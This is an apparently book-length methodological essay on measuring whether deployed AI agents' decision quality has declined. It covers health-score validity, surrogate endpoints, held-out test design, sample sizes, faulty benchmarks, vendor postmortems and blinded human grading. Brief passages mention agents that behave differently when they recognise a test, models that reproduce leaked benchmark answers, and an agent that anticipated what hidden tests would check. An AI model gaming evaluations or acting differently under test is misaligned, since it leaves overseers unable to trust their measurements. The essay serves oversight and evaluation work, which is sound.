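Even a score that predicts well may be useless if something cheaper predicts just as well. Turn the health score upside down so that higher means less healthy, and suppose it correlates at 0.50 with the weekly error rate. The share of hard invoices, which anyone can count, correlates at 0.60 with the error rate and 0.80 with the inverted score. The partial correlation measures the relationship between score and errors that remains after accounting for the share of hard invoices:

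$$\frac{0.50 - 0.60 \times 0.80}{\sqrt{(1-0.60^2)(1-0.80^2)}} = \frac{0.02}{0.48} \approx 0.04$$

Among invoices of similar difficulty, the score barely predicts errors. It had looked useful because hard invoices cause both more errors and more laborious work. The operator could drop the score and count hard invoices instead.

### Surrogate endpoints

Relying on indirect measures has caused harm in medicine. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, used in place of an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as death. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die and that certain drugs suppressed those beats, so many prescribed them.

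The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. Patients first tried the drugs, and the investigators enrolled those whose extra beats were suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they improved the metric, which was the frequency of extra beats.

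Extra beats did correlate with death, because they are often a sign of a damaged heart, which can be fatal. The drugs stopped the extra beats without repairing the heart, and could themselves set off fatal rhythms.

In 1989, the year in which the investigators stopped both drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, which set out when a surrogate can replace the true outcome. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true outcome. As textbooks usually present them, his criteria are that the treatment affects the surrogate, that it affects the true outcome, that the surrogate is associated with the true outcome, and that

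$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

The equation requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome. CAST met the first three criteria but failed this one. If the number of extra beats had captured the drugs' whole effect on deaths, fewer extra beats would have meant fewer deaths.

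An operator who repairs an agent is in the same position as the doctor. Suppose the operator gets the health score back to 0.90 by telling the invoice agent never to open the same document twice. In earlier weeks with a score of about 0.90, the agent decided 94% of invoices correctly, but after the new instruction it decides 88% correctly at the same score. Prentice's equation fails because a score of 0.90 now goes with worse decisions than before. The score may have predicted errors well until the operator acted on it, but a metric's correlation with an outcome doesn't show that changing the metric will change the outcome.

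Prentice's last criterion is hard to meet, and showing that a score meets it is harder still. With little data, the operator may see no difference between the two sets of weeks only because the estimates are noisy. A score that meets the criterion for changes to the instructions may also fail it for a new model.

A metric used as an alarm can meet a lower standard than this. If low scores have reliably accompanied bad decisions, a low score is a good reason to have a clerk investigate, as long as the next decline resembles earlier ones. Treating a recovered score as proof that a repair worked requires separate evidence.

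### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* defines its Agent Stability Index precisely enough for anyone to apply these tests to it. The index is for teams of agents and has twelve components in four groups.

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | Which tools the agents call; in what order; with what parameter values |
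| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed for a handover; how far each agent keeps to its role |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in output length; new types of error; share of interactions that people correct |

Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. The index averages the three components in each group and then applies the weights:

$$ASI = 0.30\,\bar{C} + 0.25\,\bar{T} + 0.25\,\bar{I} + 0.20\,\bar{B}$$

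An agent team's first 20 interactions serve as its baseline. After that, the index covers rolling windows of 50 interactions, and the alarm goes off when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. *Agent Drift* doesn't specify how far each window moves. Three windows span 52 interactions if they advance one interaction at a time, but 150 if they don't overlap, which is more than the 127 interactions in the paper's median workflow.

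The content of the index is lopsided. Only three of the twelve components depend on whether the agents were right: the match between confidence and accuracy, new types of error, and human corrections. Their weights are 0.10, 0.067 and 0.067. If all three fell to zero while the other nine stayed perfect, the index would be

$$1 - 0.10 - 0.067 - 0.067 \approx 0.77$$

and there would be no alarm. The case is extreme, since worse decisions would usually change the outputs too. But the paper calls human intervention the ultimate indicator of drift, and people could be overruling the agents at every step while the index lost less than 0.07 on that account.

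The index can also trigger a false alarm. Suppose the invoice agent works in a team and the company replaces its supplier database. The agents now use new tools in a new order, so the three tool components fall to 0.3, and the similarity of outputs and of reasoning falls to 0.6. If the resulting index of 0.745 persists for three windows, the operator gets an alarm, even if every decision is as good as before.

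The evidence in *Agent Drift* for a link between the index and decision quality comes from 847 simulated workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance. The simulation's own parameters determine which outputs count as correct. Task success is 87.3% in the stable workflows, with an index above 0.85, and 50.6% in the drifting ones, with an index below 0.70.

The paper correctly labels this fall in success as projected. How much success falls when behaviour drifts depends on how the author set up the simulation, so the result can't establish whether real agents show the same relationship. The p-values below 0.001 mean only that the difference between simulated groups is unlikely to be chance, and anyone can make such a p-value smaller by simulating more workflows. Some of the paper's wording could lead readers to mistake the simulated data for real data. For example, the section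 on limitations describes the data as deriving from enterprise applications in financial services.

The comparison is also partly circular. The drifting group has 0.98 human interventions per task and the stable group 0.31, and the paper presents the increase as a consequence of drift. But human intervention is one of the twelve components of the index used to assign workflows to groups, so workflows that needed more intervention were more likely to be classed as drifting. The component's weight is only 0.067, so this is unlikely to explain a threefold difference, but predicting one of its own components shouldn't count as evidence for the index. Two other outcomes, token use and conflicts between agents, overlap with the components for output length and agreement.

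The proposed remedies raise the surrogate problem. The most effective single remedy gives agents examples of their own behaviour from the baseline period. After 200 further simulated interactions, the index stood at 0.86 with this remedy and 0.67 without it. The index rewards resemblance to the baseline, so it will rise when agents copy those examples. The paper's results table for the remedies gives only changes in the index, so it doesn't show whether decisions improved.

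*Agent Drift* is still useful as a set of proposals. It breaks drift down into twelve things that software can compute, and it makes claims that others could test on real agents. For example, it claims that drift speeds up, with the index falling by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 after 300 interactions. It also claims that tests of fewer than 50 turns catch only a quarter of eventual drift.

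The index already appears in a proposal for military use. In their review of testing for command and control, Richard and colleagues cite it as a quantitative measure of behavioural degradation, without mentioning the simulation. They suggest that a measured change in how a team of agents interacts could reopen its accreditation, the formal approval to operate. They concede that such a trigger "depends on unvalidated thresholds", and sensibly would write the rule so that a better indicator can replace the current one. But until someone validates an indicator, a rule like this could suspend a sound system or leave a failing one in service.

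### Checking a score against itself

Validation can be circular even when the data come from live agents. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) combines 20 signals from running agents into a "Trust Margin" between 0 and 100 and forecasts it eight hours ahead. Liu tested the system for 15 days on a company's working agents, which did jobs such as customer outreach and message routing, and checked the forecasts against the Trust Margin itself eight hours later.

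This can show that the score is predictable, but not that it means anything. The forecasts also add little. Over 13,446 eight-hour forecasts, the best method had an average error of 1.228 points, compared with 1.229 for assuming that the score would stay the same. Liu acknowledges this near-tie but argues that his method is useful when the score moves by two to five points, where its average error is 2.87 against 3.20. However, nobody knows in advance how far the score will move.

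The same method predicted a fall every time. Its "direction accuracy" of 76.8% is therefore just the share of cases in which the score fell, even though it is well above the 50% that Liu gives as the random baseline.

Liu also defines degradation events by drops in the Trust Margin. In one part of the analysis, a drop of more than five points counts as an event, and the system detects all four. This result is almost guaranteed, because the events are defined by the same score used to detect them. Elsewhere in the paper, the number of events is two or nine, depending on the cut-off.

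One incident does provide outside evidence for the Trust Margin. Several agents' scores fell together, and engineers traced the cause to a memory leak in the server that ran the model. The joint decline showed in the scores after about 16 minutes, while the engineers took 47 minutes to find and diagnose the fault. This supports using the score to detect infrastructure faults, but it doesn't show that the score detects poor judgement, which is a different problem from a slow server. Liu states that the Trust Margin isn't meant to assess the quality of a model's output, although he introduces it as a way to address output that worsens unnoticed.

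The score can also fall because parts of the monitoring have stopped working. Sixteen of the 20 signals depend on plug-ins that Liu's framework adds to the agent. When he switched off critical plug-ins in a test environment, the score fell by 8.7 points, partly because the formula penalises missing data. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure the trustworthiness of the whole installation. But an operator who read it as a measure of judgement would conclude that the agent's judgement had degraded when only the monitoring had broken.

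### How often researchers check validity

Weak validation is also common in neighbouring fields. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 53.4% had some evidence of construct validity, but the bar was low, since a suggestion by a benchmark's creators that their design captured users' intentions better could be enough. Only 35.2% were compared with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

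*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviews research that uses language models as measuring instruments, for example to label the emotion in a text. It covers 50 such measurement tasks in 27 papers, drawn from a search of eight leading journals. Researchers checked convergent validity in 38 of the tasks (the review's text gives 39) and reported no validation in 8. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind of evidence.

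Some of the convergent evidence was weak. In eight tasks the researchers compared the language model with an off-the-shelf text-analysis tool, but in six of those they hadn't checked that the tool worked for the purpose. Desai and colleagues also found comparisons that used very small samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. In 29 of the 50 tasks the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase but never defined it. An operator who tracks "agent health" without defining it has the same problem, because nobody can tell which results would count against the score.

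Neither survey covers metrics for monitoring agents. But all of this work had passed peer review, which a company's internal dashboard usually doesn't go through.

### Why not use the criterion alone?

To validate the metric, the operator has to obtain a trustworthy criterion and compare the metric with it. A small operation that has such a criterion may not need the metric. If the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a month, a clerk can regrade them all.

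Suppose instead that the agent handles 10,000 invoices a month, and that a clerk takes 15 minutes to regrade one. Regrading all of them would take 2,500 hours a month, while regrading a random sample of 200 would take 50. The health score covers every invoice and is ready the same day. If the agent's decisions deteriorate on the second of the month, the operator could see the score fall that week, before the clerk has finished the sample.

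The two also work better together. If the operator can compute a score for each invoice, it can sharpen the estimate of the error rate from the clerk's random sample. The clerk's grades show how score and errors are related, and the operator uses that relationship to adjust for any difference between the scores in the sample and the scores of all 10,000 invoices. If the score correlates at $\rho$ with whether a decision was wrong, then $n$ graded invoices are worth about

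$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the clerk's 200 invoices give as much precision as about 220 would without the metric. With 0.5 the equivalent is 267 invoices, and with 0.8 it is 556. A mediocre metric saves the clerk only a few hours, which the operator can compare with the cost of running it. The method still works if the metric gets worse. Each month's grades provide a new estimate of the correlation, so if the score stops tracking errors, the operator loses the extra precision but still has the clerk's sample.

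The clerk could also regrade the invoices with the worst scores, which is a good way to find individual mistakes, but she would still need the random sample. If she regraded only those with the worst scores, she would overestimate the error rate and miss the bad decisions that the agent made while its score looked healthy.

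## Held-out tasks as a measure of decision quality

The clerk's monthly sample measures how often the agent decides wrongly on live work, but the error rate may rise only because that month's invoices were harder. The operator can rule this out by testing the agent on the same invoices each time. These held-out tasks have known good answers, and the operator keeps them out of the agent's training, memory and tuning and uses them only for testing. If the agent decided 80% of them correctly in March and 70% in September, harder invoices can't explain the difference.

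### Running the test

An operator could run the test every quarter in six steps.

1. Sample tasks from the agent's real work. Each day the operator diverts a few random invoices to a clerk before the agent sees them, and saves the purchase order, delivery note and bank details as they stood that day. Random selection keeps the test close to the live mix. Diverting the invoices early matters because an agent with a memory might otherwise remember how it handled them.

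2. Settle the right answers. Two clerks decide each invoice separately, using only the saved documents, and a third resolves disagreements. This reduces the risk of mistaking a clerk's error for the agent's. It also keeps hindsight out of the answers.

3. Freeze half of the set and rotate the rest. The frozen half is the fixed reference. The operator replaces the other half over time, so that the test keeps up with new suppliers and rules. If the agent does well on the frozen invoices and badly on new ones, the frozen ones may have leaked into its memory or instructions.

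4. Copy the agent with its accumulated memory, instructions, tool settings and any unfinished session. The copy works on a replica of the company's systems, so it can't pay anyone, and a fault in the live supplier database can't lower its score. The replica should look like the real thing, since some agents behave differently when they recognise a test.

5. Test the copy, restoring the saved state before each task, and then discard it. Otherwise the copy could learn from the first test invoice how to handle the second, and the live agent could carry memories of this test into the next one.

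6. Run a fresh agent on the same tasks as a control. It has the same model, harness and instructions but an empty memory.

Comparing the copy with the fresh agent helps to locate a decline.

| Copy with memory | Fresh agent | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unchanged | The memory now does harm, or does less good |
| Worse | Worse | The model, harness or instructions changed |
| Unchanged | Worse | One of those changed and the memory makes up for it, perhaps because it contains test answers |

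The control, a fresh agent with the same model and instructions, is also useful when the operator rotates tasks. If it scores lower on the new invoices than on the old ones, the copy's lower score on them is weak evidence that its judgement has degraded. The operator usually can't copy a model rented from a provider. The operator can request a fixed version, but the provider may still change the software and hardware that run it.

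Parts of this procedure are already common advice. A July 2026 guide from the software company Red Hat recommends sending a fixed set of "golden queries" to the live agent every night and checking which tools it calls and whether its reply contains the expected words. The guide leaves the quality of the agent's reasoning to a separate evaluation, and warns that the queries go stale quickly if the agent keeps changing. Testing the live agent is fine if it has no memory, but an agent with memory would gradually learn the test.

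### Decline stored in memory

Skipping the copying and testing only a fresh agent can miss problems, although it takes fewer resources and gives cleaner results. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave a coding agent, which they ran with four different models, a stream of abstract puzzles and let it write, revise and delete its own notes on how to solve them.

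| Model | Correct without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

A fresh GPT-5.5 agent would have kept scoring about 78% on repeated tests while the working agent fell to 68%. The control also helps the operator decide whether to wipe the memory. Doing so would have helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its declining memory than with none.

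These declines are probably somewhat exaggerated. The best of many noisy scores is usually lucky, so some fall from it is likely even if nothing gets worse. Several of the paper's other tests use 50 held-out tasks. If this one does too, GPT-5.5's 12-point fall is a difference of six puzzles.

A repeated experiment gives better evidence. In ten runs, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 work repeatedly through 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory, rewriting its notes with the correct solutions available. Average accuracy was 55.1% after the first pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after the tenth, with a standard deviation of about five points between runs. Since the solutions were correct, errors in them can't explain the fall. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the rewriting, which can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. For example, the invoice agent might note that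 one supplier rounds its freight charges, so differences under €5 on its invoices don't matter. After a few rewrites, the note might be reduced to "small differences don't matter".

Memory can also preserve the agent's own mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to follow the stored examples they retrieve, so a wrong decision can lead to similar ones, which the agent also stores. When the researchers added errors to the initial memory of a driving agent, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes a stored error that affects later behaviour from one that the agent also writes into new notes, in which case deleting the original record may not be enough.

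### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the operator wants to detect a fall from 80% to 70% correct. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of announcing a change in either direction when there is none (5% two-sided significance) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power). If each period uses a different set of tasks, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

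where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.80$ and $p_2 = 0.70$, $n$ is about 290. A fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 tasks in each period, because the size of the fall is squared in the denominator.

Repeating the same tasks is more efficient, since differences in difficulty between the two sets no longer add noise. What matters is how many tasks change result. Let $a$ be the share that turn from right to wrong and $b$ the share that turn from wrong to right. Then

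$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{a+b} + 0.84\sqrt{a+b-(a-b)^2}\right)^2}{(a-b)^2}$$

If 15% of tasks turn from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the operator needs about 155 tasks. On average, 23 would get worse and 8 would get better.

Both formulas assume that the results for different invoices are independent. Results for invoices from the same supplier often aren't, because an agent that misreads the supplier's layout will get many of them wrong. If results within a supplier correlate at 0.1, 290 invoices from 29 suppliers, ten from each, carry only as much information as $290/(1 + 9 \times 0.1)$, or about 153, independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem by treating all paraphrases of a question as one unit. It also cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40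 to 60% too small, which means the true errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Agents that answer differently each time

Agents often give different answers to the same task, so some results will change even if the agent hasn't. Suppose the invoice agent always gets 70% of the test invoices right, always gets 10% wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20%. Its expected accuracy is 80%. If the operator tests it twice, on average 5% of the invoices will turn from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. If the agent then starts to fail on 10% of the test invoices, all of which it always used to get right, the expected shares become 15% and 5%, as in the calculation above, and half of the expected changes are noise.

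Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of answers per question in its calculation of sample size. With $K$ runs per task in each period, a formula of this kind is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_1^2/K + \sigma_2^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the fall in accuracy, $\omega^2$ measures how much the true change varies between tasks, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the average noise of a single run in each period. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.10, $\omega^2$ is 0.09 and each $\sigma^2$ is 0.05. With one run per task, the test needs about 150 tasks (this formula is slightly simpler than the one that gave 155). With five runs per task, it needs about 86, which takes 430 runs in each period instead of 150 but leaves the clerks far fewer answers to settle. The better choice depends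 on whether runs or clerks cost more.

The comparison with a fresh agent needs a larger set of tasks, because the fresh agent's scores are noisy too. If the fresh agent hasn't changed, it takes about 230 tasks, with one run each, to show that the copy has declined relative to it.

The noise is considerable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 setups of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each setup's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. One agent based on the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average run, but would solve an estimated 76.2% at least once in five attempts and only 49.1% in all five. So on more than a quarter of the tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from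 its choice of words, didn't make the scores consistently steadier.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole task set, and a one-point gain about 36. Detecting declines of the same size should take about as many runs.

Pass/fail results for individual tasks are also noisy. Red Hat suggests running each query eight times, and gives an example in which at least 85% of runs must succeed, which means at least seven of the eight. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a query will miss that mark on about 19% of nights. With 20 such queries, about four would fail on an average night even if the agent had not degraded.

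Operators can measure the noise in their own test by running it twice on the same saved copy of the agent, since the two scores should differ only by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar test that compares two samples from one model. Any decline the method reports between them is a false positive.

### When the test set is faulty

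Even a carefully prepared task set can contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, each with automated tests that decide whether a fix is correct. Experts reviewed the problems before OpenAI released the set in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 23 February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these 138 problems.

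The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI audited only difficult problems that it had chosen, and the faulty ones number about 82, or 16% of the full set. There may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't check. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the independent research group Epoch AI, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

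OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. In one case GPT-5.2 used information from a software project's release notes to identify a parameter that the hidden tests would check for, although the task didn't clearly require it.

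OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted that advice later in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the set), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

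These faults matter less for detecting a decline than for measuring how good an agent is. An invoice with an impossible answer key is marked wrong in both March and September, so it can't create a false decline, but it does reduce the number of usable invoices. If 30% of the invoices are like that, the operator needs about 222 to have 155 usable ones.

Lenient answer keys and leaked answers are more dangerous because they can hide a decline. Some SWE-bench Pro tests accept incomplete fixes. Engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. If the invoice test checks only whether the agent rejected a bad invoice, the agent's score stays the same when it stops finding the forged bank details and starts rejecting the invoice on a vague suspicion. An agent that remembers leaked answers can also keep its score after it stops reading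 the documents.

### Declines that users noticed first

Users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse responses in early August 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally made a model produce the wrong tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was a compiler fault that could drop the most probable next token from consideration.

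Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It admits that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made it hard to trace the reports to a cause.

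The number of tasks needed may be a further reason. The misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Suppose the wrong server lowered accuracy from 80% to 60% (both figures are invented). Average accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points in the worst hour, and by the sample-size formula, detecting that drop would have taken about 2,600 tasks in each period. At the original 0.8%, average accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points, and detection would have taken almost a million tasks in each period.

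Users could notice the damage more easily because once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Under the same assumptions, testing each type of server separately would have revealed the 20-point difference with about 80 tasks on each, but somebody would have had to think of comparing the servers. Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working from broken systems, and planning to run them continuously in production. An operator with a smaller budget can at least send test tasks through the same route as live ones and report results separately for each model version and type of invoice.

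In spring 2026, users again complained before Anthropic's evaluations reproduced the problem. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, all of which Anthropic had reversed or fixed by 20 April.

The change on 26 March is the best argument for copying an agent's state. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made Claude Code clear it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product all missed the bug. A test that always starts a new session can't detect a fault like this, however many tasks it includes. Testing a copy of a session that had been idle for two hours might have revealed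 it. The case also supports behavioural health metrics, since a count of repeated actions might have risen because of a real fault.

On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction. If 3% means three percentage points and the starting accuracy was 80%, reliably detecting the drop would take about 2,900 tasks in each period, with a different set of tasks for each. A health score that rewards using less effort might well have improved while the agent got worse.

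The earliest change, on 4 March, reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort to avoid long delays. The evaluations did detect slightly worse performance, but Anthropic judged the shorter delays worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Even when held-out tasks detect a decline, someone still has to decide how much decline to accept.

### Public trackers that repeat a fixed set

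Independent testers can also watch for such declines. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Marginlab set it up in response to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. The tracker uses Claude Code without a custom harness, so it tests the product customers use.

A change on the tracker is statistically significant if it exceeds about 13.8 points for a day's 50 results, 4.8 points for a week's 350 or 2.3 points for 1,400. The tracker will miss a true fall equal to the threshold about half the time, because chance will make the measured fall smaller. For an 80% chance of detection, the true fall has to be about 1.4 times the threshold.

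| Results | Change that counts as significant | Fall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points | About 20 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points | About 7 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | About 3 points |

The daily result can therefore detect only a very large fall. A week's results could detect the fall from 80% to 70%, and a month's could detect a fall to 75%. These numbers are better than those from the earlier calculation for separate sets, mainly because the thresholds appear to have been calculated as if the baseline were known exactly. If the tracker estimated its baseline from only one earlier week, the weekly threshold would have to be about 40% higher.

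Repeating 50 tasks for a week also covers less than testing 350 different ones would. It shows fairly precisely how the agent does on those 50, but it could miss a decline in kinds of programming they don't include. Some of the 50 may be broken too, unless Marginlab removed faulty ones when it selected them.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At 5% significance, a year of daily tests will flag about 18 changes on average even if the agent never changes, and half of them will look like declines. Operators who test daily should use a stricter threshold or treat a single bad day as a reason to run more tests.

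### Cases without a clear right answer

The most serious objection to held-out tasks is that they leave out the cases where judgement matters most. If two clerks disagree about an invoice and a third can't settle it, the natural response is to drop it from the test. Suppose such invoices make up 15% of the total, and the share of the agent's decisions on them that an experienced clerk would accept falls from 80% to 50%, while the quality of its other decisions doesn't change. The test would show no decline, but an agent handling 10,000 invoices a month would make 450 more bad decisions each month.

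Programming offers some evidence that an answer can pass a check without being good. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked current maintainers of the software projects to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests. The sample covered 95 tasks and five models, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. They would have rejected many of the solutions. Because maintainers are sometimes inconsistent, METR compared the results with reviews of the original human solutions.

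The operator can still use some of the ambiguous cases, because people often agree on the worst decision even when they disagree about the best. If a delivery note lists nine boxes out of ten and says the last will follow, one clerk might reject the invoice and another might escalate it, but neither would approve full payment. The answer key can accept either decision and mark approval as wrong. The operator can also test pairs of invoices that differ in one important fact. Whatever the agent does about a €40 discrepancy on a familiar supplier's invoice, it should be more cautious if the supplier's bank details also changed last week.

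The operator still won't be able to write down an answer in advance for some cases, and those need human graders who look at the agent's reasons. The operator should record what share of invoices the test leaves out, so that nobody assumes a steady score covers them. A clear fall on the held-out tasks is strong evidence of degradation, provided the tasks, grading and test environment stayed the same. A steady score is much weaker evidence that the agent's judgement is sound, because its judgement may have declined on the invoices the clerks couldn't agree on.

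## Human grading as a measure of decision quality

Human grading can cover cases that held-out tasks leave out, and it works on live invoices. But graders also make errors. If the clerk becomes stricter over the summer, or learns which payments later went wrong, her grades can change even though the agent's decisions are as good as before.

### What the grader should see

Suppose the operator wants to know whether the invoice agent made worse decisions in September than in March. For each sampled decision, a clerk gets a file with the invoice, the agent's instructions, the records it opened (as they stood at the time) and its decision. The file leaves out what happened afterwards because of what psychologists call outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision lower once you know it turned out badly.

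Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one pair of cases, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same facts in both cases. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The true effect may be larger, since many students remembered their rating of the first version and repeated it for the second.

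*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought that outcomes ought to count, but even the 44 who disagreed gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. That group is small and the study used a single scenario, but the result suggests that the operator has to withhold outcomes from clerks, because telling them to ignore outcomes won't be enough.

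Outcome bias could easily hide a decline. By October, the agent's mistakes from March have had more than six months to surface, while many from September are still undiscovered. A clerk who knows about the March losses will probably grade March too harshly, and September will look better by comparison.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. A bad result then makes it more likely that there were warning signs. A grader has less need of this evidence with an AI agent, because the agent's trajectory records what it saw.

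The clerk also has to judge whether the agent should have looked further. Her file can list the records the agent left unopened but shouldn't show their contents. If she reads an unopened delivery note and finds a shortfall, she will probably feel that anyone would have checked it. Baron and Hershey cite Baruch Fischhoff's experiments on this hindsight bias, in which people who knew the outcome overestimated how likely it had seemed beforehand.

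### Keeping the two periods comparable

The clerk shouldn't know which decisions are recent. If she has heard that the agent may be getting worse, she may grade doubtful decisions from September more harshly than those from March. The operator can't delete the dates, because payment terms depend on them, but can shift every date in a file by the same number of days. The agent's style may still reveal the period, so the clerk can grade each decision before she reads the agent's notes. She can then guess the month, and if her guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

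The clerk grading the agent's decisions shouldn't see the health score either. If she knows it has fallen to 0.78, she may look harder for mistakes. Her grades would then agree with the score partly because she had seen it, and a useless metric could pass validation.

The grader should receive early and late decisions in one shuffled pile. If she grades March's decisions in March and September's in September, any change in her standards will look like a change in the agent. She might have become stricter after a fraud case, or more tired. Shuffling spreads these effects over both periods.

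An operator who needs monthly results doesn't have time to build such a pile, but can mix some old decisions into each new batch. Suppose the clerk passed 88% of the March sample when she first graded it. In September she passes 80% of the new decisions and 83% of the March ones when she regrades them. Her stricter standard accounts for five points of the apparent eight-point fall, leaving only three for the agent's decisions to explain. The old files need new names and dates, or she may repeat the grades she remembers, as Baron and Hershey's students did.

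### How far two graders agree

A second clerk should independently grade some of the decisions, to show how much the grades depend on who gives them.

| Invented figures | Second clerk: good | Second clerk: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clerk: good | 82 | 6 | 88 |
| First clerk: bad | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

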